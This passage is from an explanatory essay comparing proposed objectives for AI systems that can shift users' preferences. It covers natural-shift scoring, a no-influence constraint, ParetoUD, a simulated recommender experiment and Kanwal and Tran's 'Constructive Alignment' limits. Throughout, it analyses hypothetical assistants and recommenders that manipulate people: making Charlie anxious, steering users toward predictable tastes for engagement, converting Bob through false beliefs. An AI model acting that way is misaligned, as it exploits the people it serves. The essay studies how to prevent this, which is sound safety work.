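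Natural-shift scoring doesn't help Derek. He would stay ambitious if left alone, so encouragement still scores 9 over ten steps and inaction scores 0. It doesn't help Charlie either, because he would go on wanting two units of water, so his assistant still makes him anxious. In general, if someone's preferences wouldn't have changed on their own, natural-shift scoring is identical to the initial-preference objective.

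A person's preferences can also change for the worse in their natural course. Suppose a man would become addicted to gambling without his assistant's help, and the assistant prevents it. From the step at which he would have become addicted, the objective scores the assistant by the preferences he would have had as an addict, so it rewards the assistant for finding him a casino even though he isn't addicted.

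### Forbidding influence altogether

Carroll and colleagues' second repair uses the real-time objective, but allows only policies that leave the course of the person's preferences as it would have been:

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi) = P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1}\mid\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}).$$

If the agent can't influence anyone, it can't raise its real-time score by making people easier to please. The constraint protects Bob, Derek and Charlie by making the agent do nothing. For all five main examples in their table, Carroll and colleagues list only inaction (or ordinary news, for the clickbait recommender) as optimal.

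Real assistants would do no better. The preference state includes beliefs, so a tutor breaks the constraint as soon as it teaches Maya something that affects how she rates her lessons. An assistant that hides burger advertisements from Alice also breaks it if she would have seen them and come to want burgers, because the constraint requires her preferences to drift exactly as far as they would have without the assistant.

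The constraint is strict, but it doesn't cover the last action. The sequence of preference states ends at $\theta_{H-1}$, and the last action can only affect $\theta_H$. As written, the constraint therefore lets a recommender show clickbait at the final step, although Carroll and colleagues' table lists ordinary news throughout. Adding $\theta_H$ to the sequence would fix this.

The other gap comes from comparing only overall probabilities. Suppose that each summer either beach trips or city trips are cheap, with even odds. Without the assistant's influence, Alice would be equally likely to develop a taste for either, regardless of the prices. Her assistant could steer her towards whichever is cheap. Each taste would still have a probability of one half, so the assistant would satisfy the constraint while choosing her taste every summer. The designer could close this gap by requiring the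 probabilities to match separately for each set of prices.

### Requiring every version of the person to agree

The third repair allows influence, provided that no version of the person objects to the result. Write $EU_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected total that a policy earns when the single reward function $R_\theta$ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\mathrm{noop}}) \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

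Inaction always passes this test, so Carroll and colleagues add *Pareto efficiency* to keep the agent from choosing inaction needlessly. The agent must pick a passing policy for which no other passing policy would be better for some version of the person without being worse for another. They call the combination *ParetoUD*.

One of the paper's examples makes a good case for requiring agreement. A person's natural self gives 5 to a step of inaction and 0 to a step of influence, while their influenced self gives 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step. But over three steps, the real-time objective gives 15 to inaction and 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 to two steps of influence followed by one of inaction. It favors influence, against both selves' preferences, because the influenced self's scores are larger. Under ParetoUD, the AI leaves the person alone, and the two selves don't need to share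 a scale.

Their example of permitted influence is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor's stuck self would be equally happy with both, the cook would rather be a cook, and the teacher would rather be a teacher, but all three agree that staying stuck is worst. With numbers chosen to fit those rankings:

| Who is rating | Become a cook | Become a teacher | Stay stuck |
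|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck Taylor | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Taylor as a cook | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Both careers pass, and neither is better for everyone, so ParetoUD allows either. The system can then decide who Taylor becomes for any reason, such as a commission from a cookery school. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, could share the gains fairly among the selves. For example, a coin toss between the careers would give the three selves average gains of 5, 6 and 6, so the worst-off self would gain 5 instead of 2. But a rule that compares gains needs a shared scale, which ParetoUD avoids.

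Bob's case leaves no such room. Over three steps, natural Bob values inaction at 30, and each exposure lowers that total by 110. Influenced Bob would welcome the exposure, but natural Bob's objection rules it out. The result is the same whichever Bob the system meets first, because both are reachable from either starting point. If Bob starts out influenced, the system leaves him alone and he recovers. Unhappy Derek's objection likewise rules out encouraging him to write poetry.

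The drawback is that any reachable version of the person can veto an action, including versions that only serious mistreatment could produce. Suppose Alice's assistant could make her despise vegetables by mocking her for months. It would never do this, but that version of Alice is still reachable, so her objection stops the assistant from ordering vegetables today. The more persuasive an assistant is, the more versions of Alice it could produce, and the less ParetoUD lets it do. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative. They add that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers might ask whether to build it at all.

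ParetoUD also protects people less than its caution suggests. It allows Charlie's assistant to frighten him about dehydration, because even anxious Charlie would rather have the extra water. His worry lowers his scores for both outcomes equally, so it cancels out when the rule compares them. The rule compares outcomes using each self's preferences separately and never compares being one self with being another, so it leaves out the harm of becoming anxious.

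### A test with simulated users

These repairs require estimating how people would change under different policies. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a designer could do this from ordinary records of what a recommender showed and what users chose.

They used simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. A user's preferences are a direction on a circle, written as a vector $u_t$, and an item $x$ is worth $u_t^{\top}x$ to that user. The user picks an item from the list with probability proportional to

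$$P(x \text{ in the list})\; e^{\beta\, u_t^{\top} x},$$

so a larger $\beta$ makes choices more predictable. Users then shift towards more convenient preferences, which they expect the recommender to satisfy more easily, but they also give weight to the preferences they have now. All of them started near 130°. Carroll and colleagues made choices most predictable around 80° and 270°, so a recommender could earn more engagement by moving users there.

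A neural network trained on 7,500 simulated histories, each ten steps long, learned to infer preferences that would explain each choice from only the lists and the choices. It did almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules of preference change, even when its formula for how users choose was somewhat wrong.

They then trained recommenders with and without a penalty for shifting users away from two baselines: their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random. Subtracting the gap between a user's present rating and a baseline rating amounts to giving the baseline rating some weight of its own. With the equal weights they chose, the objective became

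$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sum_t \left(u_t^{\top}x_t + u_0^{\top}x_t + (u_t^{\mathrm{rnd}})^{\top}x_t\right)\right],$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user picked. This is the sum of the real-time objective, the initial-preference objective and a version of natural-shift scoring.

| Recommender | Rated by present preferences | By initial preferences | By random-recommender preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
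| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement and drove users into one small region of the circle. Judged by their initial preferences, what they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines, but it reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, though a company might not accept it.

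Those recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users. A real designer would have to train on the learned model, and when the researchers did so, the penalty worked almost as well. The model was less reliable for auditing. For the recommender trained on it without a penalty, the model's estimate of the score under random-recommender preferences was 1.48, but the true score was −1.83. An auditor using that estimate would have concluded that users with those preferences mildly liked the recommendations. The model's estimates still ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but put the two penalised ones in the wrong order.

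The same sum can be worked out for the earlier examples:

| Case | Policy | Real-time | Initial-preference | Natural-shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derek, ten steps | Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Derek, ten steps | Keep encouraging | −90 | 9 | 9 | **−72** |
| Charlie, ten days | Do nothing | −10 | −10 | −10 | **−30** |
| Charlie, ten days | Keep him anxious | −46 | −1 | −1 | **−48** |
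| Bob, influenced at the start, three steps | Do nothing | −80 | −300 | −80 | **−460** |
| Bob, influenced at the start, three steps | Always expose | 300 | 300 | −100 | **500** |

The mixture protects Derek and Charlie but locks Bob in. Derek's protection also depends on the point values. If ambitious Derek gave each step as a poet 6 points instead of 1, each step would add −10 + 6 + 6 = 2, and the assistant would encourage him.

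The experiment with simulated users is decent evidence that preference shifts can be estimated without ever observing preferences, if people make choices and their preferences change roughly as the simulation assumes. Because Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed the simulation to reward manipulation, the experiment is no evidence that real recommenders manipulate anyone. The researchers expect real preferences to change in more complicated ways, for instance through beliefs about the world, and think modelling this might take far more data.

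The baseline is also doubtful. Ideally, the researchers would have used the preferences of someone who could see all the available content and choose freely among it. A random feed removes the recommender's steering, but it is still a feed, and it too shifted the simulated users' preferences.

### Why Bob and Diana get different verdicts

Every objective discussed so far has the same result for Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer, as for Bob. The initial-preference objective, natural-shift scoring, the no-influence constraint and ParetoUD all leave natural Bob alone and tired Diana on the couch. The real-time objective converts Bob and gets Diana exercising. But many readers would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, perhaps because energised Diana seems closer to the person she wants to be.

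Carroll and colleagues turn this into a general argument about objectives. Their example is a single problem that begins at random with either Bob or Diana. The states, actions, payoffs and transitions are the same for both, so a general rule that uses only those must treat Bob and Diana alike. If the right answer is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, every such rule gets one of them wrong. A designer could write a special rule for each of them, but not for every hobby, diet and political opinion that a general assistant might affect.

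A critic could deny that the right answer differs between the two cases. Carroll and colleagues say that nudging Diana might be paternalistic, since she doesn't want to be bothered. If so, leaving both people alone is correct, and several of the objectives already lead the AI to do that.

Denying that the two cases have the same structure seems more promising. They match only because the model omits whatever makes readers judge them differently, such as whether the person came to hold false beliefs or could easily change back. A model that included those details would distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on an incomplete model, but reply that designers can't hope to record everything morally relevant and get people to express it as rewards. More careful scores wouldn't help much either, because Diana's numbers can't be meaningfully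 compared with Bob's unless both use the same scale.

The argument therefore establishes a practical limit, not an impossibility. Payoffs alone are not enough to choose an objective, and anyone who adds the missing facts has already made a moral judgement about which facts matter.

### Limits on how a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran add some of those facts in *Constructive Alignment*, which they presented at a workshop in January 2026. They record the person's beliefs $b_t$ and preferences $\theta_t$ separately. They also separate what the AI does from how its designers present it, so that an investigator could tell a manipulative policy from a manipulative interface. The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but only through policies that stay within five limits.

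The limit closest to the earlier repairs is *bounded influence*. It measures the distance $d$ between the person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a reference policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}.$$

Unlike the no-influence constraint, this allows ordinary helpfulness. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the reference policy instead of inaction, so Maya's AI tutor could teach her as much as a person would.

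However, the details need work. Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula caps how far the person may be from the baseline at any moment, however slowly they got there. The budget $B$ also penalizes lasting changes heavily. If a tutor gives Maya a permanent love of statistics that puts her 0.5 from the baseline, she uses 0.5 of the budget every year and exhausts a budget of 5 in ten years.

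The limit is also too lenient because it compares averages. Suppose Alice would have stayed at 0 on a political scale from −1 to 1, but a system moves her to one extreme or the other with equal probability. Her expected position is still 0, so the measured influence is zero. The no-influence constraint would rule this out because it compares whole distributions.

The remaining limits address what kind of change the system causes:

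- *Inner coherence* caps the conflict between a person's layers of preference, $\sum_t \gamma^t D_{\mathrm{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{coh}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{coh}}$ measures how much the layers disagree about what to do, $s_t$ here combines the world and the person's beliefs, and $\gamma$ can discount later conflict. An assistant could reduce Alice's conflict by helping her resist burgers, or by persuading her to stop caring about her health.
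- *Reflective endorsement* caps how much the person regrets the whole course of events at the end, $D_{\mathrm{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\mathrm{refl}}$, where $\tau$ is the full record of what happened. It would count against making Derek a poet. But influenced Bob has no regrets, so by itself it has the same weakness as the final-preference objective.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind someone's preferences don't grow, $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$, where $\mathcal{E}$ measures error. This would block Bob's conversion if the conspiracy theories are false, and Charlie's anxiety if the assistant exaggerates the danger. Read literally, it is too strict, since people forget things without any help and even an inactive assistant could break it.
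- *Empowerment under uncertainty* tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it.

The limits work better together than any one of them does alone. Bob's conversion satisfies inner coherence and reflective endorsement but fails epistemic integrity. This makes progress on the problem of identical structure, because Bob's case differs from Diana's once the model includes the fact that his new beliefs are false and hers aren't.

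But Kanwal and Tran report no experiments. They present their formulas as a starting point and leave open how to measure each quantity, how much of it to tolerate and which reference policy to use. They also acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing course is harmful, as with addiction. Researchers would have to define these quantities before they could run a test like the one on simulated recommenders.

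### How the repairs compare

The table includes two repairs from earlier sections. Path-specific objectives give the AI no credit for effects that pass through the person's preferences, and periodic refreshes update the target.

| Repair | Side effects | Instrumental change | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objective | Remain | Removes the gain from causing them | Removes the gain from preventing change, but Bob stays locked in |
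| Periodic refresh | Remain, though Derek's unhappiness ends sooner | Remains between refreshes | Remains if the person asks to stay as they are |
| Natural-shift scoring | Remain: Derek becomes a poet | Remains: Charlie becomes anxious | Mostly removed if the designer calculates the natural course once |
| No-influence constraint | Removed, including welcome ones, apart from the gaps above | Removed, apart from the gaps above | Removed, apart from the gaps above |
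| ParetoUD | Allowed only if no reachable self prefers inaction | Allowed on the same terms, so Charlie becomes anxious | Influenced Bob recovers |
| Penalised recommender objective | Reduced in simulation | Reduced in simulation, but a large enough gain outweighs the penalty | Can remain, because initial preferences still count |
| Constructive Alignment | Limited on paper; untested | Limited on paper; untested | Limited on paper; untested |
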